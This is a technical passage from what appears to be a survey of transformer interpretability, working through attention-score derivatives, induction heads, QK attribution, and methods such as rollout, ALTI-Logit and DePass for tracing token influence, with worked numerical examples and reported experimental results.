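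The effects sum to zero, apart from rounding. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) derives this as a general identity, which holds because attention weights, like the probabilities computed from logits, depend only on differences between scores. The effects don't sum to zero in a model with a learned sink term, because raising all the real scores takes weight from that term.

The figures in the last column are slopes, so they are accurate only for small changes. Raising the score of position 1 by a full unit increases its weight to 0.80 and lowers the logit by 0.41 instead of 0.49. For the removal of a position from the competition altogether, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, divide the slope by the weight that remains. For position 1 that gives

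$$\frac{-0.486}{1 - 0.60} = -1.215$$

as the position's effect, so blocking attention to it should raise the output from 0.91 to 2.125. Direct calculation agrees, since the other three positions contribute 0.85 and rescaling their weights to sum to 1 gives 0.85/0.4 = 2.125. The estimate is exact here because nothing nonlinear follows the head.

Setting the value at position 1 to zero would instead lower the output by 0.06. Both figures are correct. The small positive one measures only what the head copies from position 1, while the large negative one also includes the attention that position 1 takes from the other positions.

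Wahba and colleagues use the blocking estimate to find the heads that connect a generated word to an image. In six models that process both images and text, blocking these heads changed the word's score more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria.

The same slope affects what a head learns. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) shows that gradient descent raises the scores of positions whose values would reduce the loss more than the head's current average does, and lowers the rest.

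### The value and key channels together

Changing a token usually changes both its value and its key. Xu and colleagues give the full derivative for one head and a source position $j < t$. In the notation used here it is

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial \hat{x}_j} = a(t,j)\left[\,W_OW_V + \frac{(p_j - o_t)\,q_t^{\top}W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\right]$$

The term $W_OW_V$ is the value channel, which changes what the head reads. The other term is the key channel, where $q_t^{\top}W_K/\sqrt{d_k}$ converts a change in the vector at $j$ into a change in score, and $p_j - o_t$ converts the change in score into a change in output.

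The two channels can have opposite effects on the logit. If a small edit at position 2 raises the token's projected value along $u_w$ by 0.2 but lowers its score by 0.1, the value channel changes the logit by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the key channel changes it by 0.773 × (−0.1) ≈ −0.077. The logit therefore falls, even though the edit makes the token's content more favourable to $w$.

Both channels include the factor $a(t,j)$, so if a head gives a position no attention, a small change there has no effect through that head. A large change still can, because it can raise the attention weight. Xu and colleagues describe a head with two positions to attend to, a sink with a score of 0 and another position with a score of −20. The other position gets a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the derivative is practically zero. But if different content at that position would give it a score of +20,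 replacing the content moves nearly all the attention there and flips the output.

An attention weight close to zero therefore does not prove that a token was irrelevant, since the token's content may have caused the low weight. Such extreme cases seem rare in practice. Xu and colleagues examined 11,746 pieces of text that programs had inserted into prompts and that Qwen3-8B used in its output. Each received at least 1% of the attention in 11 or more heads.

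### What goes into a score

The QK matrix turns two vectors into one score, and it is linear in each of them. If we hold the normalisation fixed and write the stream at $t$ as a sum of parts $x_t^m$ and the stream at $j$ as a sum of parts $x_j^n$, the score splits into a term for every pair:

$$s(t,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m\sum_n (x_t^m)^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j^n$$

The parts can be the embedding and the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. In the first layer, the embedding is the only part on the query and key sides, so the score depends only on the two tokens and their positions. From the second layer on, a pair may include information that an earlier head moved from another position. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition when the earlier head's output enters the key, and Q-composition when it enters the query.

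A change to the query alters all the scores at once. Suppose an earlier layer writes information at $t$ that raises the score of position 2 by 0.2 and lowers that of position 1 by 0.2. To a first approximation, the logit in the four-position example rises by 0.2 × 0.773 + 0.2 × 0.486 ≈ 0.25. If that information came from a fifth token, the head's direct contributions don't show that token's role in the increase.

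### Induction heads

The best-known case of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), uses the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. The mechanism needs two layers:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head at each position attends one place back and writes which token it found there. The stream at position 3 then represents both "C" and "comes after B".
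2. In layer 2, the induction head at position 5 forms a query from the current token, "B". This query matches keys that contain "comes after B", so position 3 gets a high score.
3. The head's OV matrix copies the token at position 3, which raises the logit of "C".

Suppose the match gives position 3 a score of 5 and the other four positions score 0. Position 3 then gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 4) \approx 0.97$. If full attention to "C" raises its logit by 6, the head adds 5.84 to that logit. Without the previous-token head, all five positions would score 0, each would get a weight of 0.2, and the head would add only 1.2.

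The "B" at position 2 is therefore responsible for about 4.6 logits, although its direct contribution to "C" through the induction head is zero. All of its influence passes through the key at position 3. An analysis that freezes the attention weights would attribute the whole 5.84 to position 3.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account in small attention-only models. The induction heads found the right positions even in random token sequences repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The matrix that compares the current token with the token before the attended position had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if it matches identical tokens. When the current token had not appeared before, the heads attended to the first token.

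*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the dependence on previous-token heads in larger models by disabling eight or nine of them. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on artificial repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to zero, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 4.40%. The results for the other two models are weaker. OLMo 1B started at only 1.00%. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, disabling the previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but disabling random heads also reduced it to 1.30%.

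In a decoder-only model, the current token is visible, so its own embedding can supply the query, and the earlier head is needed mainly for the key. Masked diffusion models can't get the query this way because the position they are predicting is blank. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that an early head in such a model has to write the blank's neighbour into the query as well as the source's neighbour into the key.

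In real text, the current token has often appeared several times before, with different continuations. If "C" followed "B" twice and "D" followed it once, and all three matches have the same very high score, the head gives "C" twice as much attention as "D", matching the counts. With lower scores, positions that don't match keep some of the attention. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can in this way compute smoothed estimates like those of classical word-count models, which reserve some probability for continuations absent from their data.

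Heads in the same model also differ in which earlier tokens they weight most. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) found that when a token has occurred several times, some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B give more weight to the token after its latest occurrence and some to the token after its earliest, while others have weights that depend on the tokens before the match.

Different tokens can also match. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the end of "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The query represents a line ending in the vowel sound the two words share, and the key represents a line break after that sound. The OV matrix then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

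### Tracing a score to features

To explain such a match, an analyst needs to know what the query and key represent. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits them into features rather than the outputs of heads and MLPs, which rarely help because each output mixes many kinds of information. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of the directions in this set have a recognisable meaning. Each term of the score then pairs one feature at $t$ with one at $j$, and the paper calls the list of these terms QK attribution. A bias and an error term cover what the features miss.

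In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku has read about "Aunt Mary Sue" and must continue a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two feature pairs raised the score independently. With invented numbers, the terms might look like this:

| Feature in the query | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The four terms add up to a score of 3.7. The off-diagonal terms are small, which reflects what Kamath and colleagues observed. A single pair of directions could not produce this pattern, so the head was matching on at least two things at once.

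A head that attends for an understandable reason may still have no bearing on the prediction. Kamath and colleagues therefore also compute head loadings, which measure how much each head carries from a source feature to a feature in the next layer. With activations $\alpha_j$ and $\alpha_t$ and feature directions $f_j$ and $f_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$\alpha_j\,\alpha_t\;a^h(t,j)\;f_t^{\top}W_O^hW_V^h f_j$$

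This is the formula for a direct contribution, with a feature replacing the unembedding direction. Loadings identify the heads that matter for a given step, and QK attribution then explains where those heads attend. The method breaks the residual stream into features at every layer because the number of chains of heads between two layers grows exponentially with the distance between them.

The model had to continue the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An earlier analysis with frozen attention could show only that information about "Sally" moved from the name to the final position. QK attribution showed that the heads responsible matched names in general and names of aunts or uncles in particular.

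Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key at "Sally", in those heads only, and left the values unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names. This is direct evidence for the key channel, since the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The edit had to cover roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, because other heads compensated for the missing attention. When the researchers froze attention in the unedited heads, editing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

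An earlier head carried the "aunt" feature to "Sally", as in the two-step mechanism. That head's attention score came mostly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title preceding name" feature in the key, so it was not matching on position alone.

**Multiple choice.** Kamath and colleagues studied a model that answered "B" when asked which year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The key at option B contained a "correct answer" feature, and the query contained a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. A constant part of the query also favoured correct answers regardless of context. When they suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and injected it into option A or C, the model's answer changed in ways that supported this account. They could not trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs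 from other positions.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that this can't be the general mechanism, because when the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents their states from depending on the question. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% with the question first. In three combinations of Llama model and task, the heads with the largest direct effects were almost the same in both orders.

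The argument from the mask is sound, but the overlap in heads is weaker evidence. Ranking heads by direct effect shows which heads write the answer, but not why they attended where they did, and one head can match different features in different prompts. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text, the answer-selecting head in Haiku matched many other pairs of features, for example in sentiment classification and dialogue. In each case, the key marked some content as relevant, and the query came from a position where the model was about to produce that content. When the options come first, the query might contain the answer itself and match it against each option's content.

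When a model judges whether a statement is right, its answer can depend on which heads attend to an earlier token. When Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found "concordance" heads that attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and "discordance" heads that did so if they didn't. The features that these heads read at "banana" didn't clearly distinguish the two cases. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries shifted their attention and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 was right.

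The query can also determine which relation a head uses. When prompted with the French for "the opposite of 'small' is", Haiku predicts "grand". Suppressing the "opposite" feature in the query made the model predict words for "small" instead.

### What an explained score leaves out

An attention weight depends on the scores of all the available positions, so fully explaining one score does not determine its weight. If ten other positions score 0, the 3.7 in the "Mary Sue" table gives a weight of 0.80. If one of those ten scores 6 instead, the weight falls to 0.09, even though the feature pairs that produce the 3.7 are unchanged. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same point about scores between features read from the model's weights.

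Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method computes the terms at every position, including negative terms, but an analyst has to search by hand for the inhibition that kept a head from attending to some other position. They also left out the effect of position, which should matter if a text mentions two aunts and the head must attend to the more recent one. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still studied one query and one key at a time, and wrote that they would miss any logic that depends on competition among keys.

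An attention head can work mainly by inhibition. Luger and colleagues studied one head that attends from a country to a city that doesn't belong to it. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one of the five was foreign. The country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. Queries for countries had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of their own cities and 0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were similar (0.17), so the QK matrix had reversed the relation.

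In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a" with a weight of 0.87. The weight depended on more than these two tokens, because the passage was about Zambia and an earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues account directly for the competition between positions. They split the query and key along the main directions of the QK matrix, estimate how much each piece affects the attention weight, and remove the most important pieces until the weight falls below a threshold. After each removal they recompute the softmax over all positions, so a piece counts only if it favours the chosen position over other positions. On the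 name-completion task in Gemma-2 2B, the resulting explanations had 215 connections on average, compared with 7,086 for an older method that used raw scores.

These smaller explanations are not always readable. An automatic test checked whether a short description of each signal fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. The description fitted the strong-signal texts significantly better for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

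Another approach starts with a feature the analyst has already chosen. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare query-key pairs that share a feature with pairs that differ in it, which isolates the directions the head uses to match that feature. In a small trained model, swapping two keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one position to the other. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, the method also shows how much of an attention score the chosen features leave unexplained. It becomes unreliable when a head's query and key vectors encode more features than they have dimensions.

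Training can also make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained a model to use few connections between positions. In the retrained model, accounting for 90% of the influence between features took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than in ordinary GPT-2.

### A census of heads in Mistral-7B

Case studies pick out heads with a visible job, which may give a misleading picture of attention as a whole. In November 2026, Oskin, in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in 100 passages from four novels, each 2,048 tokens long. About 60% of all attention went to sinks. The rest divided as follows:

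| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The reading position itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% |
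| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |

A little over half of the non-sink attention stays within 64 tokens. Induction accounts for very little of it, despite its prominence in research. Oskin did not disable any heads, so the census shows where they attend but not what each one contributes.

Hardly any head specialized in one kind of target. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse, and the typical head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its main target. This is partly due to how finely the categories were divided. When Oskin merged them into four broad families, 191 heads counted as almost purely local, but 674 still mixed local and distant attention.

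An attention score adds up many matches, so a head can favour nearby tokens, names and repeated words at the same time, and which of these gets the most attention after the softmax can vary between texts. A head can also do unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues found one in Haiku that links the two parts of a year such as "1" and "776", joins the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to another to measure the width of a line. Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs. Later layers can tell such outputs apart because a head writes in many directions, whereas a single MLP neuron writes in only one. In a census that averages over texts, a head like this looks diffuse even if it does just one job at a time.

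A small group of heads did most of the useful distant copying. Oskin chose 16 heads using half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Thirteen heads appeared in both selections, all in layers 15 to 22. The test added one rule to a simple word-based predictor: copy whatever followed the current token at the place where these heads attend. This raised agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the latest occurrence instead added 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule that chose an occurrence from the text alone added just under 1 point.

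These heads favour longer matches. Averaged over all heads, a token that followed a one-token match got 1.7 times the usual attention for that distance, and one that followed a two-token match got 3.8 times. For one head in layer 18, the figures were 21 and 176. But the heads also chose well where the preceding words didn't help. In one novel, they completed "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. In roughly 80% of the cases where the heads were right and the longest-match rule was wrong, the place they chose had no preceding token in common with the current text.

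This flexibility has limits at longer range. Oskin hid an item among three similar items in a long document and asked about it either by name or by a description that shared no content word with it. With the item 32,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B answered about nine in ten questions that used the name and almost none that used the description. At 1,000 tokens, it answered at least nine in ten questions that used the description. The model can match a question about "the pet" to a nearby passage about "the cat", but far back in the text the query and the key seem to need the same word.

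## How influence travels through intermediate positions

An induction head finds its target because an earlier head has written one token's identity into the next position's vector. Heads can also move content in stages, with one head copying something from token $i$ into the vector at position $j$ and a later head copying it from $j$ to $t$. The direct contribution of position $j$ then comes partly from token $i$.

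This is normal in the middle layers. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium into the token's own embedding and a contextual part. The embedding's length stays at about 3.1, while the contextual part's grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. The two have a cosine similarity of about −0.35, which suggests that later layers partly overwrite the embedding. Some of the growth probably comes from MLPs working on the token's own vector rather than from other tokens. In an encoder model, *On Identifiability in Transformers* found strong mixing from layer 3 on, though the original token usually remained the largest single contributor at its own position.

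Finding information about a token in a vector is weak evidence that the token matters there. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that a decoder-only model almost surely gives different texts different vectors at the last position, and that training does not change this. Their algorithm, SipIt, rebuilds the whole text from that vector. Position $j$ is the last position of the text up to $j$, so its vector almost surely determines tokens 1 to $j$. It is more useful to measure how much of what a later head reads at $j$ came from token $i$.

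### Two heads in a row

Take a head $g$ in one layer and a head $h$ in a later one, freeze the attention weights, and leave out normalisation and MLPs. Write $W_{OV}$ for a head's OV matrix. Head $g$ adds $\sum_i a^g(j,i)\,W_{OV}^g x_i$ at position $j$, and head $h$ at $t$ then reads this from every $j$:

$$\sum_{j\le t} a^h(t,j)\,W_{OV}^h\sum_{i\le j}a^g(j,i)\,W_{OV}^g\,x_i=\sum_{i\le t}\Big(\sum_{j=i}^{t}a^h(t,j)\,a^g(j,i)\Big)\,W_{OV}^hW_{OV}^g\,x_i$$

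The sum in brackets is one entry of the matrix product $A^hA^g$, where each $A$ holds one head's attention weights. Because both the attention matrices and the OV matrices multiply, the two heads together behave like one extra head, which researchers call a virtual attention head.

For "refund order please", suppose the two heads attend as follows:

$$A^g=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.3&0.3&0.4\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^h=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.1&0.7&0.2\end{bmatrix}$$

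The last row of $A^hA^g$ is (0.72, 0.20, 0.08). At "please", head $h$ puts only 10% of its attention on "refund", but the combined weight on "refund" through both heads is 72%, because $h$ attends mostly to "order", where $g$ attended mostly to "refund".

Whether anything useful arrives depends on the other product. Suppose "refund" has the vector (1, 0) and

$$W_{OV}^g=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}^h=\begin{bmatrix}0&1.5\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}^hW_{OV}^g=\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

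Head $g$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 2), head $h$ turns that into (3, 0), and the pair adds 0.72 × (3, 0) = (2.16, 0) at "please". If head $h$ read only the first coordinate, it would discard everything $g$ wrote, and the pair would add nothing from "refund" despite the weight of 0.72.

### How many routes there are

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, extended this calculation to networks of any depth. With $L$ attention layers of $H$ heads and no residual connections, every route passes through one head per layer, which gives $H^L$ choices. Residual connections let a route skip layers, so the number of choices with exactly $l$ heads is

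$$\binom{L}{l}H^l$$

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads:

| Heads on the route | Choices of heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| Any number | about 23 trillion |

Each choice of heads also allows many choices of intermediate positions. From position 1 to position 1,000, a two-head route can pass through any of the 1,000 positions, and a three-head route has 500,500 possible pairs of intermediate positions.

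Most of these routes may carry very little influence. Dong and colleagues proved that in a network of attention layers alone, with weights below a certain size, the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector extremely fast as depth grows, because repeated averaging removes the differences between tokens. They concluded that attention networks with residual connections rely mainly on short routes and behave like a collection of shallow networks. Their proof doesn't establish how far this holds in a full model, since MLPs slow the convergence and the routes share attention weights that depend on the whole input.

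### Tracing with attention weights alone

Multiplying matrices adds up all the routes without listing them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, used this for attention rollout, whose only input is the attention weights. In each layer it averages the heads' attention matrices into one matrix $A^\ell$, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and then multiplies the layers together:

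$$R=\big(\tfrac12A^{L}+\tfrac12I\big)\cdots\big(\tfrac12A^{1}+\tfrac12I\big)$$

Row $t$ of $R$ gives each token's estimated share. If $g$ and $h$ are the only heads in a two-layer model, the shares for "refund", "order" and "please" are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42. The last layer's attention alone would give 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. At the last layer, rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. They also compared the scores with gradients on a sentiment classifier, where the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

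Rollout leaves out OV matrices, MLPs and normalisation, so an attention sink with 70% of the attention and a tiny value vector gets the same share as a token with 70% and a large value vector. It also assumes an equal mix of attention and the identity in every layer, although heads in some layers add much more to the stream than heads in others. Because shares are never negative and rollout doesn't use an unembedding direction, it can't show that a token lowered a logit or favoured one candidate over another. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that the causal mask in a decoder biases rollout towards the first tokens, and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

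### Adding values and logits

ALTI-Logit, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, combines a better estimate of the mixing with direct contributions to a logit. It needs the attention weights, the OV matrices and the vectors from one run. For each position, it splits the output of an attention layer and its residual connection into one vector per source position. It then measures how close each of these vectors $z$ comes to their sum $y$:

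$$\text{proximity}(z,y)=\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z-y\rVert_1,\;0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $y=(3,1)$ is the sum of (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1). Then $\lVert y\rVert_1 = 4$, and the three vectors are at distances 2, 3 and 5 from $y$. Their proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so their shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

Multiplying the matrices of shares for layers 1 to $\ell-1$, as rollout does with attention, gives $M^{\ell-1}(j,s)$, the estimated share of token $s$ in the vector that position $j$ supplies to layer $\ell$. ALTI-Logit then multiplies each position's direct contribution by these shares:

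$$C_w(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j\le t}c_w^{\ell}(j)\,M^{\ell-1}(j,s)$$

where $c_w^{\ell}(j)$ is the direct contribution of position $j$ through all the heads of layer $\ell$. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction of "time" after "Once upon a". In one layer, positions 2 and 3 contribute 10 and 4 logits. The token "upon" makes up half of the vector at position 2 and a quarter of the one at position 3, so it gets

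$$10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$$

logits. The remaining 8 go to the other tokens. If each position kept only its own token, "upon" would get 10.

ALTI-Logit gives each token a single share of the whole vector at $j$, which can misstate the token's influence when a later head reads only part of that vector. Suppose the vector is (1, 1), with (1, 0) from "upon" and (0, 1) from "Once", so each token has a share of one half. If the later head reads only the first coordinate, everything it copies came from "upon", but ALTI-Logit still gives half the credit to "Once".

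ALTI-Logit holds the divisor of each normalisation at its observed value. It lists the outputs of the MLPs at $t$ separately. Its shares treat each vector as an average of vectors from the layer below, so they leave out the MLPs at intermediate positions. In tests on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models, ALTI-Logit and plain direct contributions usually ranked known grammatical clues about equally well. ALTI-Logit did better when the clue was far from the prediction, especially when a verb had to agree with a distant subject. This indirectly supports the idea that distant words more often act through intermediate positions.

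Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the same proximity measure to draw a graph of routes for each prediction. Starting from the last vector at $t$, the method computes how large a share of that vector each head and source position contributes. It keeps the connections whose share exceeds a threshold, moves to the vectors those connections come from, and repeats down to the embeddings. Each MLP is a single connection from a position to itself, so the method need not divide the MLP's output among tokens. Normalisation again uses a fixed divisor.

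In GPT-2 Small, the graphs for the Mary-and-John sentences contained most of the heads that earlier intervention experiments had found. They also contained heads that are active in almost any text, such as previous-token heads. Ferrando and Voita removed these general heads by subtracting the results for similar sentences with three different names. Their method processed a batch of 50 examples in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search by intervention.

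The graphs for Llama 2-7B show some of the local relaying that makes contributions by position misleading. Some of the most important heads in the lower layers carry information from the earlier pieces of a word to its later pieces, so a direct contribution from the last piece may belong to the whole word. By contrast, the vector at the first full stop in a text took in almost nothing from attention or MLPs in most layers, and it served much the same role for later tokens as the start-of-text token.

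The threshold can hide influence that is spread over many connections. If 50 connections each have a share of 1%, a threshold of 4% removes all of them, although together they make up half of the vector. The proximity rule also compares each piece with the whole vector instead of with an unembedding direction, so the graph is the same for "Mary" and "John". A piece that opposes the sum gets a share of zero.

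### One component for each token

A more exact approach replaces shares with vectors. At every position $i$ and every layer, it stores a separate component for each input token $k$:

$$x_i=\sum_{k\le i}x_{i,k}+b_i$$

where $b_i$ collects constants that belong to no token. At the start, $x_{i,i}$ is the embedding of token $i$ and all other components are zero. Each attention layer then moves every component separately with the observed weights. This avoids the problem of "upon" and "Once", because a head that reads only the first coordinate takes nothing from the component (0, 1). Normalisation divides each component by the divisor of the full vector, so the pieces still add up.

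In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) carry each input token's component through to the logits. They measure a token's importance by subtracting its component from the logits and computing how far the log-probability of the next token falls. In OPT-125M, these importance scores correlated only weakly with attention weights. The correlation was strongest in the first layer, where the input vectors have not yet mixed information from different tokens. The strongest predictor of a high score was how often the earlier word and the predicted word occur together, which mattered more than grammatical links or references to the same person or thing.

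Once the analyst fixes the weights and divisors, the split through the heads is unique, but for the MLPs the analyst must also choose a rule. Oh and Schuler replace each neuron's nonlinear function with its tangent line at the observed input. The slope multiplies each token's component, and the intercept goes into the constants. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the neuron's observed output and divides it among the components using a softmax over what each adds to the neuron's input. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which works backwards from the logit, divides in proportion to the inputs but limits how large the shares can become when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel.

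Suppose a neuron sets negative inputs to zero and receives 3 from one token and −1 from another, so it outputs 2. If each unit of output adds 1 to the logit, the three rules give:

| Rule | Credit to the first token | Credit to the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line | 3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Softmax | 1.96 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| Proportional, with a limit | 1.88 | −0.63 | 1.25 |

The softmax rule gives the second token a small positive credit even though that token lowered the output. The limited rule loses part of the total. The tangent-line and softmax rules both give credits that add up to the right logit, but they disagree about the second token, so a correct total isn't enough to show which rule is correct.

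All three rules also fail to credit a token for switching a neuron off. If two tokens contribute 3 and −4 to the neuron's input, the output is zero and neither token gets credit, although removing the second would raise the output to 3.

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-2-13B by masking the tokens with the highest scores. This lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking tokens chosen by gradient or attention methods, for both factual completions and the sentences with two names. When they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, the methods performed about equally.

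Another DePass experiment illustrates the difference between positions and tokens. The researchers gave models a question together with false information and trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the residual stream associated with untruthful content. An older method, TACS, masks the tokens at positions whose vectors point in that direction. DePass traces the direction back to the input tokens that produced it and masks those. On a set of factual questions, false information cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 57.52% to 10.16%. Masking with TACS raised it to 25.68%, and masking with DePass raised it to 43.13%. Across six models and two sets of questions, DePass did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two exceptions were Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

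The cost grows with the square of the text's length. A 1,000-token prompt needs about 500,000 component vectors in each layer instead of 1,000.

### Working backwards from the prediction

With frozen weights, the order of multiplication does not matter. If the unembedding direction of the candidate token is (1, 0), the pair of heads $g$ and $h$ contributes

$$0.72\;\,(1,0)\,W_{OV}^hW_{OV}^g\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}=2.16$$

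from "refund". A forward method starts with the token's vector on the right and has to repeat the work for every token. One can also start with the unembedding direction on the left. Multiplying it by $W_{OV}^h$ gives (0, 1.5), and multiplying that by $W_{OV}^g$ gives (3, 0), which the analyst can then compare with every token's embedding.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces predictions this way with one forward and one backward pass. The method also follows the query and key of each head. In the MLPs of Llama-style models, which multiply two functions of the input, it sends part of the credit through each function. The analyst sets how credit is split in both the heads and the MLPs. Because the method approximates the softmax, its scores also no longer add up exactly to the logit. In the paper's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored better overall than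 rollout, Information Flow Routes and DePass on all three datasets.

A method that follows queries and keys can credit tokens that only affect where a head attends, such as the earlier "B" in the induction example. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) divides a head's credit among the source positions according to what each supplied. It then sends one third of each position's credit back through that position's value, one third through its key and one third through the query at the reading position. This equal split is another choice that the model's equations do not dictate. The method holds the normalisation divisor fixed, as the others do.

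Chen and colleagues checked the routes against the known mechanism for the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 Small, in which one group of heads changes the queries of the Name Movers so that they attend less to the repeated name. This group appeared in every case, with a median rank of 1, when they traced back from the Name Movers' queries, but in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10, when they traced back from the keys. The method can thus separate influence on a head's queries from influence on its keys.

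It also detected the suppression of the repeated name. The second "John" got 7.3% of the positive credit for predicting "John". In control sentences where no name repeats, a name in the same place got 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself. Information Flow Routes gave 7.2% to a name in the control sentences, whether the target was that name or an unrelated one, because its scores do not depend on the target.

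For ordinary text, Chen and colleagues erased tokens from the most to the least important and then in the reverse order. The gap between the two resulting probability curves averaged 0.085 for their method, 0.084 for Information Flow Routes and about zero for a random ranking. On this test, following queries and keys gave almost no advantage over Information Flow Routes, the simpler method. Components in the first layer also received high credit on every prompt, including prompts that did not contain the task, so high credit does not show that a component was necessary, which requires an intervention to establish.

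### What the attention graph can rule out

Xu and colleagues take a different approach and calculate an upper limit on influence. Their proof that a position without an attention route has no first-order effect comes from a bound on how strongly a small change in part of a prompt can affect each later vector. Write $B^{\ell}(j)$ for the bound at position $j$ after layer $\ell$. It starts at 1 for positions inside the changed part and at 0 elsewhere, and each layer updates it:

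$$B^{\ell+1}(j)=\kappa^{\ell}(j)\,B^{\ell}(j)+\mu^{\ell}(j)\sum_{h}\sum_{i<j}c^{\ell,h}(j,i)\,a^{\ell,h}(j,i)\,B^{\ell}(i)$$

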